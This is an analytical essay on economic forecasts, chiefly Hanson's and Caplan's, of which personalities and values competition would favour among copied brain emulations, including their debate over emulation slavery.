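# What values economic competition would select for in a population of brain emulations

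## How competition decides which people are copied

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of one particular human brain closely enough to act as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. Writers on the future have asked since the 1990s what would follow if somebody did, because software is easy to copy. A firm that could run one good lawyer on a computer could run a million copies of her if it had enough computers. Most people would have no copies. What the resulting population enjoyed, believed and cared about would then depend heavily on whose brains were copied.

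The forecasts differ sharply. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expected an able, work-centred elite ("em" is his word for an emulation). Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, expected docile servants. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected groups of copies whose members would give up their own existence for the group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Scott Alexander feared that competition would eliminate most of what people value. All of these forecasts rest on the same economic reasoning about what happens to wages when workers can multiply at will.

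### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causal chain that produced them, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may match the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

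Making an emulation would require a detailed scan of a brain, good models of how each type of brain cell responds to signals, and computers able to run the emulation. It would not require understanding how the brain thinks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the task to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she knows the language it is written in. So even if employers could not redesign a mind, they could still choose which one to copy.

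Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no one had recorded every spike from every neuron in any animal's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that in 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulated fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025).

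Once one human emulation was running, a second would cost little more than the hardware. The copy would start with the original's memories, skills and habits, then diverge as its experiences differed. Nobody would have to raise or train it. The human whose brain was scanned is the founder, and all the copies descended from that founder form a clan. A spur is a copy made for a short task, often of an hour or so, and then ended or retired. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an em economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever the worker would have learned from the task is lost.

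### From cheap copies to low wages

If an emulated lawyer earns far more than the rent on her computer, whoever runs a second copy of her can collect the difference. The copy doesn't need savings. In Hanson's 1994 version, an investor lends the money for the hardware and the copy repays it out of wages. But each new copy adds to the supply of legal work, which lowers the wage, and to the demand for computers, which may raise the rent. Copying continues until a copy earns little more than its hardware costs to run, which is the near-subsistence wage.

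Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In a passage from the book that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson adds that most of the premium for rare ability disappears, because the most skilled em can be copied as many times as any other. Firms today hire few lawyers relative to janitors partly because lawyers are expensive, so ems in a similar situation would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

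The mechanism works even if most people don't want to copy themselves. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some uploads, perhaps even most, might not accept the reasoning that leads an emulated contract lawyer to make copies. But if even a few accepted it, and there were too many of them to collude on price, they would keep copying themselves until the wage fell to about the lowest that any of them would work for. Many of the other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and copies of a single person could make up a large fraction of the profession.

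A small difference in productivity can decide which workers are copied. Suppose worker A produces 105 units of work an hour and worker B produces 100, on identical hardware that rents for $1 an hour. While a unit sells for 2 cents, A earns $2.10 an hour and B earns $2.00, so both are well worth copying. As copies accumulate, the price of a unit drops. At 1 cent B only breaks even, but A still clears 5 cents an hour, so copies of A keep coming. The price settles at about 0.95 cents, where A's earnings just cover the hardware and B, earning about 95 cents an hour, falls about 5% short of the rent. In an ordinary labour market B would only earn slightly less than A, but here B cannot pay for the hardware it needs to exist. Shulman makes the general point that under competition this intense, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computing resources, and those who live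 on wages can no longer afford the necessities.

To find work, B must outperform A at some task, per dollar of hardware. Comparative advantage, the textbook reason why less able workers still find jobs, would not be enough. It depends on the ablest worker having limited hours, so that she gains most by spending them on what she does best. A's hours are not limited in that way, since another copy of A requires only another computer.

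Output per dollar of hardware depends on values as well as talent. Suppose a third worker, C, is as quick as A but insists on an hour of leisure for every nine hours of work, with the computer running throughout. C averages 94.5 units an hour, which is less than B. Unless the rest improves C's work enough to make up for the lost time, C won't be copied, despite being an excellent worker. If spurs cut the cost of a job by a half or two thirds, a founder who won't make them because they involve letting a copy end gives up an advantage many times larger than A's 5%.

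Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-run financial return. Emulations too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and so eventually would those who copied themselves simply because they enjoyed it. Spending on leisure or comfort would survive only where it raised long-term productivity, so the winners would not necessarily be as poor as possible.

### Where the second-best survive

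Real labour markets are more complicated than the example. Hanson gave a fuller rule in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*. The wage for a type of job falls to the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that job.

The cost of training can reverse the result of the example. Suppose training someone for a job costs as much as 1,000 hours of hardware, and each trained copy then works for 1,000 hours. If ten copies are made, training adds 10% to the cost of each hour worked. This outweighs A's 5% edge if B already knows the job and A does not, so no investor will pay to train A. If a thousand copies are made, training adds only 0.1%, and A's edge far outweighs it. Small specialised occupations can therefore keep employing people who would be outcompeted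 in large standardised ones.

Different tasks also call for different people. In *The Future of Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected that a few clans would dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each product category, and that probably no clan would make up more than a third of the total. He also noted in 1994 that a large family of copies may think too much alike to do well in trades that reward originality.

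Competition for jobs may be imperfect. A clan could agree to limit its own numbers to keep its price up. Early arrivals could entrench themselves through their greater experience and track record. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every niche if scanning were expensive enough compared with copying. In the book he adds that the best-known clans would discriminate against less common ones. Both effects reward being early or familiar rather than being the best worker, which weakens the link between productivity and number of copies.

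Hanson estimates that by the time laboratories have scanned 1,000 humans to compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to emulated minds, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. Most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He gives a lower number in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, where most ems are copies of the best few hundred humans. With perhaps ten billion people available to scan, even 1,000 is only about one person in ten million.

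A factor of four leaves considerable slack. If a job's wage is twice the cost of hardware, B can still cover that cost despite its 5% shortfall, and B disappears only if employers can easily replace it with A. Hanson chose his parameters either as the likeliest values or as simple ones that would support further analysis, so they describe a scenario and are not measurements. We can be more confident about the direction of the pressure than about its strength. Large differences in output per dollar would decide who gets copied in most jobs, while small differences would do so mainly in big, uniform occupations.

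### From the 1994 essay to the book

Hanson first published the argument in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology, where he framed it as a claim about evolution. He reasoned that human values must once have suited the growth of human populations, but that selection can no longer keep up because human generations are slow compared with economic change. Copying would remove this delay and transmit values from "parent" to "child" far more reliably than upbringing does. Hanson concluded that the dominant values would soon be those of the few early uploads "with the most extreme values, willing to work for the lowest wages".

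Between the essay and the book, Hanson developed a formal growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, machines first raise human wages by making workers more productive in the jobs they keep, and later lower wages by taking over those jobs. *The Age of Em* appeared in 2016, with a revised and longer edition in 2018. The book emphasizes productive ability more than the essay did, and willingness to accept low pay somewhat less. This is one reason readers of the two can form different ideas of who the winners would be.

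Both works assume that copying is cheap, competition is strong and regulation is light. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also assumes that emulations arrive while human-like labour is still worth paying for, and in the book he guessed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would by then be less than halfway to human abilities. Jim Rutt, interviewing him on The Jim Rutt Show, objected that there would be little point in emulations if designed software reached human abilities first. Hanson replied that if emulations were the best workers in some substantial share of tasks, his analysis would still apply to those tasks, and other machines would do the rest.

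### Three ways a population's values can change

Suppose that half of an emulated population is religious at first, and nine tenths is religious after some generations of copying. Three processes could explain the change. In selection of persons, the process that removed B, clans with devout founders multiply while the others dwindle, without anyone changing her mind. In alteration of minds, employers train or edit emulations after scanning and keep the versions that work best. In adaptation to conditions, the same people, unedited and in the same proportions, turn to religion because they are poor and work long hours.

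Hanson and Shulman draw on all three. In 1994 Hanson mentioned altering emulations with the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture, combined with the ability to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point. He did not advocate this, and suspected that human variety would make it unnecessary. Shulman describes a more systematic procedure, in which an organisation subjects thousands or millions of copies of one emulation to different teaching methods, tests them, builds the next generation from the best performers and deletes the rest. In the book, Hanson expects the brain's complexity to keep such changes modest. He thinks weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting are more likely than the loss of a whole human capacity.

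These processes can also reinforce one another. In the 1994 essay, investors look for candidates whose values are "extreme and pliable", so the choice of whom to copy favours people who are most easily changed by alteration or hardship.

Hanson gives two reasons for expecting religious ems, and they need different evidence: religious people are more productive, and poorer societies tend to be more religious. The first is about differences between people, and studies of workers can test it. The second is about how hardship affects almost anybody, so if it is right, ems would become more religious whoever their founders were. The effects would also differ in how long they lasted. Attitudes caused by poverty might fade if ems grew richer. If selection had made ems religious, the people with other values would be gone, unless somebody had kept their scans and was willing to pay to run them.

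## Hanson's forecast of an elite, hard-working and conservative population

Hanson describes the typical em as an exceptionally able person who works most of the day, likes the work and holds rather old-fashioned opinions. He ranks ems with Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*. In his chapter summaries, he says they tend to be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. They are usually married and religious, and get up early. They value honour, order and hierarchy more than most people in rich countries do now, and care less about leisure, travel and variety.

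Hanson bases part of this forecast on which people would be selected, and most of the rest on how they would adapt to poverty, long hours and age. A reader can reject either argument and accept the other. Hanson calls his conclusions educated and often weak guesses. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, his interviewer Andy Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Hanson told Fitch that few of the details depend on one another, so the prediction about religion, for example, could be wrong even if the one about working hours is right.

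### From productive people to productive ems

In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply to Caplan's review, Hanson proposes the few hundred most productive people alive as the best analogy for ems. The comparison with billionaires and heads of state is about rarity, since most ems would have office jobs. An em bookkeeper would be as outstanding among bookkeepers as a gold medallist is among runners. Hanson told Fitch that the first customers would want software engineers and lawyers more than chief executives, because there is far more demand for them.

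Hanson argues that most ems would be smart, conscientious and gritty, because people with these traits are more productive today and employers would copy the most productive people. He reasons the same way about extraversion, agreeableness, low neuroticism (little tendency to anxiety and low mood), marriage, religion and early rising.

This argument is stronger than it looks, because when employers take only one person in ten million, even a correlation too weak to notice in an office can produce a lopsided population. Suppose that religiosity and productivity both follow bell curves and that the correlation between them is 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The most productive one in ten million people are on average about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, so they would average about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in religiosity. Roughly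 seven in ten of them would be more religious than the average human. If the correlation were 0.2, more than eight in ten would be.

But if the correlation is minus 0.1, seven in ten would be less religious than average, the opposite of Hanson's forecast. The calculation also assumes the relationship holds among the very best workers. Religion could correlate with steady work among ordinary employees but not with whatever separates the best lawyer in the world from the thousandth best.

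An employer who copies the best lawyer gets her faith along with her legal skill, whether or not religion makes anyone work better. But the forecast depends on whether the people who are most productive today would still be the most productive in em jobs. Early risers may do well now partly because offices open early. An em's employer could save a copy of a night owl at her sharpest hour and start every later copy from it, which would remove her disadvantage.

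Marriage is harder to carry over, since a scan of one brain doesn't include a spouse. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and thinks older copies of two people might arrange lasting matches between younger copies of them. Fitch pointed out to him that if one partner is more successful, some copies will have no spouse. Intelligence and conscientiousness should carry over more easily, because they help in almost any skilled job.

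Hanson also expects ems to behave like people who gain and keep power today. They would promote themselves more, flatter their bosses, criticise them less and ask directly for what they want. The analogy with successful people is weaker here, because flattery can get someone promoted without raising output. In a reply on Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that employers should have much more accurate information about ems' productivity than slave-owners had about their slaves', especially since most ems would descend from a few exceptional humans. If so, flattery would probably matter less when employers choose whom to copy than it does in promotions now.

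The founders' age further complicates the forecast. Hanson thinks the first founders would be people at the height of their careers, because customers would immediately pay most for them. They would also have to be willing to let a scan destroy their brains, which is unusual. But he told Fitch that companies would very quickly switch to younger, more flexible founders, and might ask parents to let them destructively scan very promising children. Since companies couldn't know how much grit a child would have in middle age, they would have to choose children who seemed promising, put the young ems through varied and risky training, and copy the ones who turned out best. Much of the personality forecast would then depend on the training as well as on whose brain the company had scanned.

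The prediction about working hours has more historical support. Hanson suggests that ems might work 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it), which is 72 hours a week with one day off, or 84 without. In his reply to Caplan, he cites average working weeks of 68 to 75 hours for men in the United States, France and Germany between about 1820 and 1850. So ordinary people have worked nearly this much, and people who enjoy their jobs could presumably do it more willingly.

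The population as a whole would work even more than these hours suggest, because Hanson expects most ems at any one time to be spurs, and therefore at work. They would still remember time off, since he expects ems at their productive peak to recall a hard-working youth followed by a good deal of recent leisure.

### How poverty could bring back farmer values

Hanson's second argument would apply even if companies chose founders at random. It depends on a theory about why rich and poor societies have different values.

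For most of human history, people lived in foraging bands of roughly 20 to 50. Foragers shared big game, disapproved of bragging and open dominance, and spent a lot of time on music, stories and play. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, required people to stay in one place, do tedious work, defend property and accept differences in rank. Hanson thinks this felt wrong to people whose inclinations had evolved among foragers. Farming societies got them to do it anyway through pressure to conform, backed by religions whose gods punished wrongdoing.

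Wealth weakens that pressure, because people with savings are better able to defy their neighbours. On this theory, as industry made people rich, they drifted back towards forager attitudes, favouring more leisure, tolerance and self-direction and less religion. If near-subsistence wages returned, people would fear the old threats again. Hanson told Fitch that an em society would also find it useful to impose those pressures, for the same reasons farming societies did.

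Hanson cites surveys of national values as evidence. People in poor nations put more weight on conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work and trust in authority, while people in rich nations put more on individualism, tolerance, pleasure, nature and leisure. He says values also vary along a second axis, unrelated to wealth, from small-family values, which emphasise achievement and dominance, to community values, which emphasise humility and caring. Most of the theories he mentions imply that community values are stronger in denser regions. Em cities would be extremely dense, so ems might be unusually community-minded as well as conservative.

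Hanson points out some exceptions to the theory. At work, people in rich countries behave like what he calls "hyper-farmers". They accept detailed orders and frequent public ranking that most farmers would have resented, because their incomes depend on it. Ems would presumably accept these things too, with poverty reinforcing a habit that people in rich countries have kept.

Hanson expects attitudes to sex to be an exception to ems' general conservatism. Farmers disapproved of sex before and outside marriage more than foragers did. Since ems don't need sex to reproduce, he expects em societies to leave it more to individual choice, with attitudes remaining closer to those of foragers. He also expects ems to be less sexual than people are now.

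Hanson expects ems to reverse the recent decline in religious belief and ritual, perhaps with more group singing. Existing faiths could continue, although their clergy would have to settle new questions, such as how many sinners there are if a man sins and a company then makes a thousand copies of him.

Hanson is cautious about the theory. He writes that ems "may have more farmer-like conservative values", and he told Fitch that the underlying account of history was questionable but plausible enough. The main difficulty is that ems would earn barely enough to exist, yet would never have to go hungry, fall ill or get dirty, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. If farmer values are a response to hunger and disease, comfortable ems might never develop them. Hanson's remarks about savings better fit another explanation, that farmer values are a response to depending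 on other people's approval for survival. In that case ems would be more vulnerable than most farmers, because an em who loses its job may be unable to pay for the computer it runs on.

How exposed ems would be depends on how close their wages came to subsistence. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *The Age of Em* complains that the book leaves it unclear whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. In a reply under the review, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that 10% would be typical. At that wage, an em who saved the whole surplus would have to work for ten months to survive one month without a job. Such ems would have very little independence, though the reviewer argues that one could equally call them rich people with high living expenses, which may be a fair description of their comfort.

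### Whether poor people are conservative

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan argues that the theory starts from a mistake, because income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. He says rich people and rich societies are more socially liberal and more economically conservative, and that an author who uses "conservative" in some other sense should warn the reader.

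Hanson replied that he had just cited studies showing strong correlations between the wealth of nations and their cultures, and had explained in some detail the kind of conservatism he meant. He said the book would be tedious if he listed the other meanings of every term. Caplan answered on Econlib that the word has one primary meaning, which differs from Hanson's, and that readers would be confused.

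By this stage Caplan and Hanson were mostly arguing about vocabulary. Caplan agrees that richer societies are more socially liberal, and most of Hanson's predictions are about social matters: religion, marriage, hierarchy and respect for authority. But Caplan's objection does matter for Hanson's prediction that ems will value sharing less than people do today, as he says farmers did compared with foragers. If Caplan is right that richer people are more conservative about economics, poorer people should be more favourable to redistribution, and so should poor ems. Hanson separately expects little redistribution among ems because their wages would vary little and the inequality between families that has driven most redistribution in the past would be low. But this is a claim about the policies ems would adopt, and they might still value sharing.

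Another problem with the evidence, which neither of them raises in this exchange, is that poor nations differ from rich ones in many ways besides income. An em society would resemble rich nations in being urban, highly specialised and technically advanced, and its first members would remember growing up in the industrial world. Hanson notes that wealthy elites in farming societies who gathered near cities often went back to forager-like habits in leisure, art and sex. This fits his view that wealth caused the change, but it fits equally well with the idea that city life did. Since ems would be both urban and poor, the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

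### What age would add

People today are most productive between about 40 and 50. Hanson expects ems to peak later, at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries depending on the job, and he expects most ems to be near that peak. After that, their minds would become too inflexible to compete and they would retire.

He then applies what is known about older people. Ems would prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, lie less, commit fewer crimes and worry less. They would be more trusting, composed, agreeable, conscientious and open, and men and women would differ less. Their intelligence would consist more of accumulated knowledge and less of quickness with unfamiliar problems. These predictions are reasonable for an em of 60, but there is no evidence about people of 200, and a trend that holds between the ages of 30 and 70 could level off or reverse long before then.

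Age and poverty would also have opposite effects on some attitudes. Hanson acknowledges this about war, which he thinks poorer ems would be more inclined to fight and older ems less. The same conflict applies to trust, which he lists both as a value of rich nations and as an effect of age. Greater openness is also hard to reconcile with a weaker taste for variety. He doesn't offer a way to weigh these effects against one another, so the combined forecast is less certain on these points than either argument alone.

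### Which process produces which trait

The table sorts Hanson's predictions by the main process that would change the population's values, and notes where he also relies on another process. Hanson doesn't sort them this way.

| Prediction | Reason | Main process |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, grit, conscientiousness, extraversion | People with these traits are more productive today | Selection of persons |
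| Long hours and love of the job | The most productive people are workaholics; low wages also leave little room for leisure | Selection of persons, with some adaptation |
| Religion | Religious people are more productive; poorer societies are also more religious | Selection of persons and adaptation, about equally |
| Few depressed or lovesick workers | Employers go back to a copy saved before the trouble began | Alteration of minds |
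| Honour, order and hierarchy | Poverty makes social pressure effective again | Adaptation to conditions |
| Permissive attitudes to sex | Reproduction no longer depends on it | Adaptation to conditions |
| Calm, honesty, trust | Most ems are old | Adaptation to conditions |
| Loyalty in unusual situations | An em can't tell whether the situation is a simulated test | Adaptation to conditions |
| Gratitude and acceptance of one's place | Most ems remember agreeing to the purpose for which someone made them | Adaptation to conditions |
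| Outrage at the theft of minds | A stolen copy could face torture or slavery | Adaptation to conditions |

Age fits the scheme imperfectly. Growing old changes a person without changing whose brain the company scanned, so it belongs with adaptation. But employers would also choose the age at which to copy each worker, and a person at 60 has a rather different character than at 25.

The prediction of low neuroticism has the broadest support, since Hanson expects it to result from the choice of founders, the replacement of unhappy copies and age. The prediction of respect for hierarchy depends much more on the theory about poverty. This trait should also vary within the em population. Hanson expects wages to be fairly equal but wealth to be very unequal, partly because ems who don't die can go on accumulating it. If wealth frees people from farmer values, the richest ems should be noticeably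 more liberal than the rest, but just as clever and conscientious.

### What reviewers accepted and doubted

The reviewer at Bayesian Investor was fairly sympathetic, finding that Hanson gives relatively ordinary answers to strange questions, relies where possible on standard, if often obscure, academic work, and admits uncertainty better than most authors. The reviewer mainly doubted Hanson's assumptions, including that engineers could for a long time make only modest changes to emulated minds, at most doubling IQ. If that assumption is wrong, the traits of today's productive people would soon stop being a guide to those of emulations, because employers could build the traits they wanted.

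A reader who reviewed Hanson's book on the site Hardcover doubted the trait forecast more directly, arguing that even if selection gave ems 10% more of some trait, other changes in their lives would usually alter that trait by more. This is a good objection to forecasts based on the weaker correlations, but it is less persuasive for traits such as intelligence, where choosing the top few hundred people in the world would produce a very large difference.

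The same reader argued that with only several hundred founders, individual quirks would matter more than general trends. That depends on how equal in size the clans were. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that selection gives each founder a seven in ten chance of being more religious than average. With 300 clans of equal size, chance would typically move the religious share of the population by less than three percentage points. If 20 clans did nearly all the work, chance would typically move that share by about ten points. Within a single occupation, where Hanson expects a few clans to dominate, the quirks of two or three founders could easily outweigh any trend. Most lawyers might be devout and most engineers atheists only because of who happened to be best at each job.

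Caplan rejected Hanson's forecast of ems' traits more completely. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he called it silly to discuss ems' love lives and religiosity at all, arguing that employers would choose the most robot-like humans to copy.

Hanson has since returned to how competition shapes values in his work on cultural drift. In the book he called the present a "dreamtime", a brief period in which wealth protects people from the consequences of badly adapted habits, such as having too few children to replace themselves. In the *Transcript of EP 235* of The Jim Rutt Show, he discusses how even a society's deepest values can change within one lifetime. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that ems, or other AI at roughly human level, might end the drift. He writes that most people resist letting markets control more of human life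 but seem more willing to let markets control the lives of AIs, and that competition among AIs could be strong enough to keep a culture well adapted.

In the book, Hanson mainly forecasts competition among ems, but here he treats competition as a possible remedy. He also thinks people could prevent it if they became too fond of AIs, gave them rights and protected them from the market in many of the ways they now protect humans. Such protection for ems would weaken both of his arguments, because employers would have less freedom to choose whom to copy and ems would have less reason to fear poverty.

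## Caplan's forecast of docile servants, and Hanson's answer

Caplan doubts that people would give ems any such protection. He expects humans to own ems outright and to copy whoever makes the best servant, so that most ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He and Hanson argued about this in blog posts through the summer of 2016, in a public debate that October and again in 2017. Both assume that competition would favour the workers who produce the most for their cost, but they disagree about what those workers would be like.

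### Caplan's argument

Caplan argues that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, so most people would not see ems as human, and the law would not treat them as human either. Humans would also control the beginning of the em economy, deciding which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. If neither conscience nor law prevented it, humans could own the copies.

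Caplan thinks an owner's only selfish reason to treat workers well is uncertainty about what they can do. An owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine tenths of his workforce, including people who were doing their best. Copying removes much of this uncertainty. The owner can make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and record what they achieve. Every later copy then has to match that record or suffer horrible pain.

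Threats and supervision cost money, so an owner does better with workers who don't need them. In a follow-up on Econlib, Caplan points out that slave-owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile. An em's owner could avoid that expense by scanning somebody docile. Caplan compares the resulting population to farm animals and sees little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

In his original review on Econlib, Caplan describes the likely founders as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson expects workaholics too, but sociable ones who promote themselves and ask for what they want. Caplan adds that Hanson greatly overstates the difference between a future with ems and one with designed AI. Hanson predicts em behavior from human behavior, and this stops working if employers copy only the most machine-like people.

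### How much of Hanson's forecast is at stake

Caplan concluded that at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that most of those details had nothing to do with docility. He argued that wages would fall, the economy would grow quickly and firms would train a few copies and use many, however docile the ems were. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

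Caplan took his pages from the book's sections on economics, organisation and sociology, which make up half of it, and judged them in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It. He wasn't sure how to score them but settled on "only 80% wrong". Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Of the 23 passages Caplan quoted, Hanson set aside four in which he thought Caplan had misread him, disputed a word or given no verdict. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those disagreements depended on ems being robot-like, and if they were not counted as disagreements, the figure would be 31%.

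The two scores are closer than they look. Caplan commented "Very vague, but ok" on three of the passages that Hanson counted as agreement. Without those three, the score is 12 out of 16, or 75%. A score based on 19 passages from five pages could also easily differ from the figure for the whole book by ten or twenty points.

The six disagreements about robot-like ems matter more than the total for forecasting ems' values. Hanson describes ems who identify with their clans, sometimes disagree openly with their own copies and want excuses to escape social pressure. Caplan replies that ems would identify with their owners' interests, would have little reason to disagree and would never make excuses. Even if Hanson is right that most of the book would survive this criticism, Caplan could still be right that its account of ems' characters would not.

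### Whether people would sympathise with ems

Caplan expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in video games. He bases this partly on episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change abruptly once people learn that someone who looks human is a machine. He doesn't believe that ems would be conscious, and says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson called Caplan's view "a bizarrely numerological moral theory" because it made moral value depend on the number of protons in a creature's atoms.

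Hanson thinks ems would quickly win people over because they would be more articulate and expressive than most humans. As Econlib (2017) reports, he offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that survey respondents would want to avoid hurting robot characters who acted very much like humans. Caplan declined, saying that most people who endorse vegetarianism don't practise it, and that survey answers about ems would predict behaviour even less well. He offered instead to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AIs.

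Caplan is right that the law matters more than what people tell a survey. But his bet would run only while he and Hanson were both alive, and he puts the chance of ems within a century at about 1%, so he would probably win without anyone having met an em. The first ems would also have human relatives and colleagues who remembered them, unlike video game characters and most AI.

### Volunteers and fatal scans

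Even if most people felt nothing for ems, employers would still need founders to scan. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that because the first scans would be fatal, founders would have to volunteer, presumably expecting decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill them. Successful people in a world that forbids slavery have little reason to die to become somebody's property.

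Hanson makes the same point with an allegory in *Imagine A Mars Boom*, on Overcoming Bias. An extremely valuable material is found on Mars, and competing organisations need a thousand people to go there and extract it. The trip is one-way and so expensive that it pays to send only the best workers. Many people on Earth regard these Martians as aliens who fall outside ordinary morality. Hanson guesses that the Martians would be free, rich and famous rather than docile slaves, because the prospect of slavery would put off the workers the organisations wanted.

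The allegory does show that a lack of public sympathy need not lead to slavery while employers compete for scarce volunteers. But the Martians can't be copied. If they stop work, their employers have to find another thousand people and ship them to Mars, so they keep their bargaining power after they arrive. A founder loses most of her bargaining power when the scan is complete. The woman who signed the contract is dead by then, and if the company breaks its promises, her copies can sue only if a court will hear them.

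Hanson partly concedes this in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. He writes that if the law allowed slavery and anyone enslaved even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. His switch to child founders weakens the argument further, because parents would make the choice. The need for volunteers therefore protects ems only while the law enforces the terms they volunteered under.

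Employers could also look for people who don't mind being owned. One of Caplan's readers suggested copying those who enjoy servitude. The drawback is a smaller pool of talent. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to be owned, and agreeing is unrelated to ability. Out of ten billion people, this leaves ten million candidates. An employer who wants the best thousand would then take one in ten thousand of the candidates, instead of one in ten million of the whole population.

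On the bell curve used earlier, the willing servants would average about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, compared with 5.4 for the best thousand overall. If each standard deviation is worth a fifth of average output, the servants would produce about 14% less. Owning them would be worthwhile only if it cut costs by more than 14%.

### What an owner would save

An owner might not save that much. As Hanson told a commenter on Caplan's review, ems cost money whether or not anyone pays them. If a free em's wage is 10% above the cost of its hardware, as guessed earlier, an owner who pays only for the hardware saves about 9%. With a saving that small, the free elite would win in the example above.

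A reader of Hanson's post on slavery took this further. If ems earned only 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1% would use up the owner's entire gain. The reader thought this was the best protection against slavery that ems would have. Another reader, commenting on a later Overcoming Bias post, used similar reasoning against the idea that employers would prefer docile ems because they don't ask for high pay. In an em economy, this reader argued, everyone has to accept the market wage or go without hardware, so assertive ems would be just as cheap.

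This argument is weakest for the early period, when there are few ems and each earns far more than its hardware costs. The owner of the first emulated lawyer could keep nearly all her fees. Legislators would be deciding what rights ems had during the same period, and owners would have a lot of money to influence them. Even later, if wages were twice the cost of hardware, as Hanson's factor of four allows, owning a worker would save half her wage.

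An owner could also profit by getting more work out of an em on the same hardware, even at subsistence wages, if coercion does make people work better.

### Whether obedience raises output

Hanson doesn't think it does in most jobs. He distinguishes several ways of dividing control between a master and a worker. Under what he calls full control, the worker decides almost nothing and the master uses pain to force particular actions, as in rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under mixed control, the worker decides many of the details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some of the income. Slave-owners more often used mixed control in complex jobs, where they needed workers to be attentive, pleasant or inventive, and Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex. He also thinks an employer could get the same benefits from a free worker who owed a debt, without harming motivation as slavery does.

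In his reply on Econlib, Caplan objects that research on motivation mostly studies people who are free to quit. They would leave if their employer hurt them, so the research can't show what pain would do to people who can't quit. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. He agrees that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers were normally unproductive, but says the camps were meant to crush enemies more than to produce anything.

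The objection is fair, though the example doesn't prove much, because nobody knows how quickly the same scientists would have worked without the threat. Their employer also wanted a single result, an explosion, which was easy to recognise. An owner would find it harder to tell whether legal advice was good.

Caplan explains the milder treatment of skilled slaves differently. He thinks owners couldn't tell how much these slaves were capable of, and that test copies of ems would solve this problem. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, replied that this works only if tasks stay much the same for a long time. If ems run so fast that three or four years pass for them between a human owner's daily checks, they are about as well supervised as sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers might run even faster and experience millennia between checks.

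An owner could use other ems as overseers, but McCluskey expects em managers to sympathise with their workers, as human managers do. Spurs, which Hanson thinks would do most of the work, would be easier to control, because the owner knows very well what to expect when a spur spends an hour on a task that thousands of other copies have done. But testing one copy can't show the owner that a later copy noticed a flaw in a contract and kept quiet.

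Caplan's ideal servant is docile and needs very little terror, so the main issue is whether docile people are good at their jobs. Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, but he found that personality researchers group it with being submissive, dependent and pliant. People who score high on these traits tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to experience. Hanson says that neurotic people are less productive and that the effect of openness varies by job. That leaves only agreeableness in docility's favour, and the data on how it relates to pay are also complicated.

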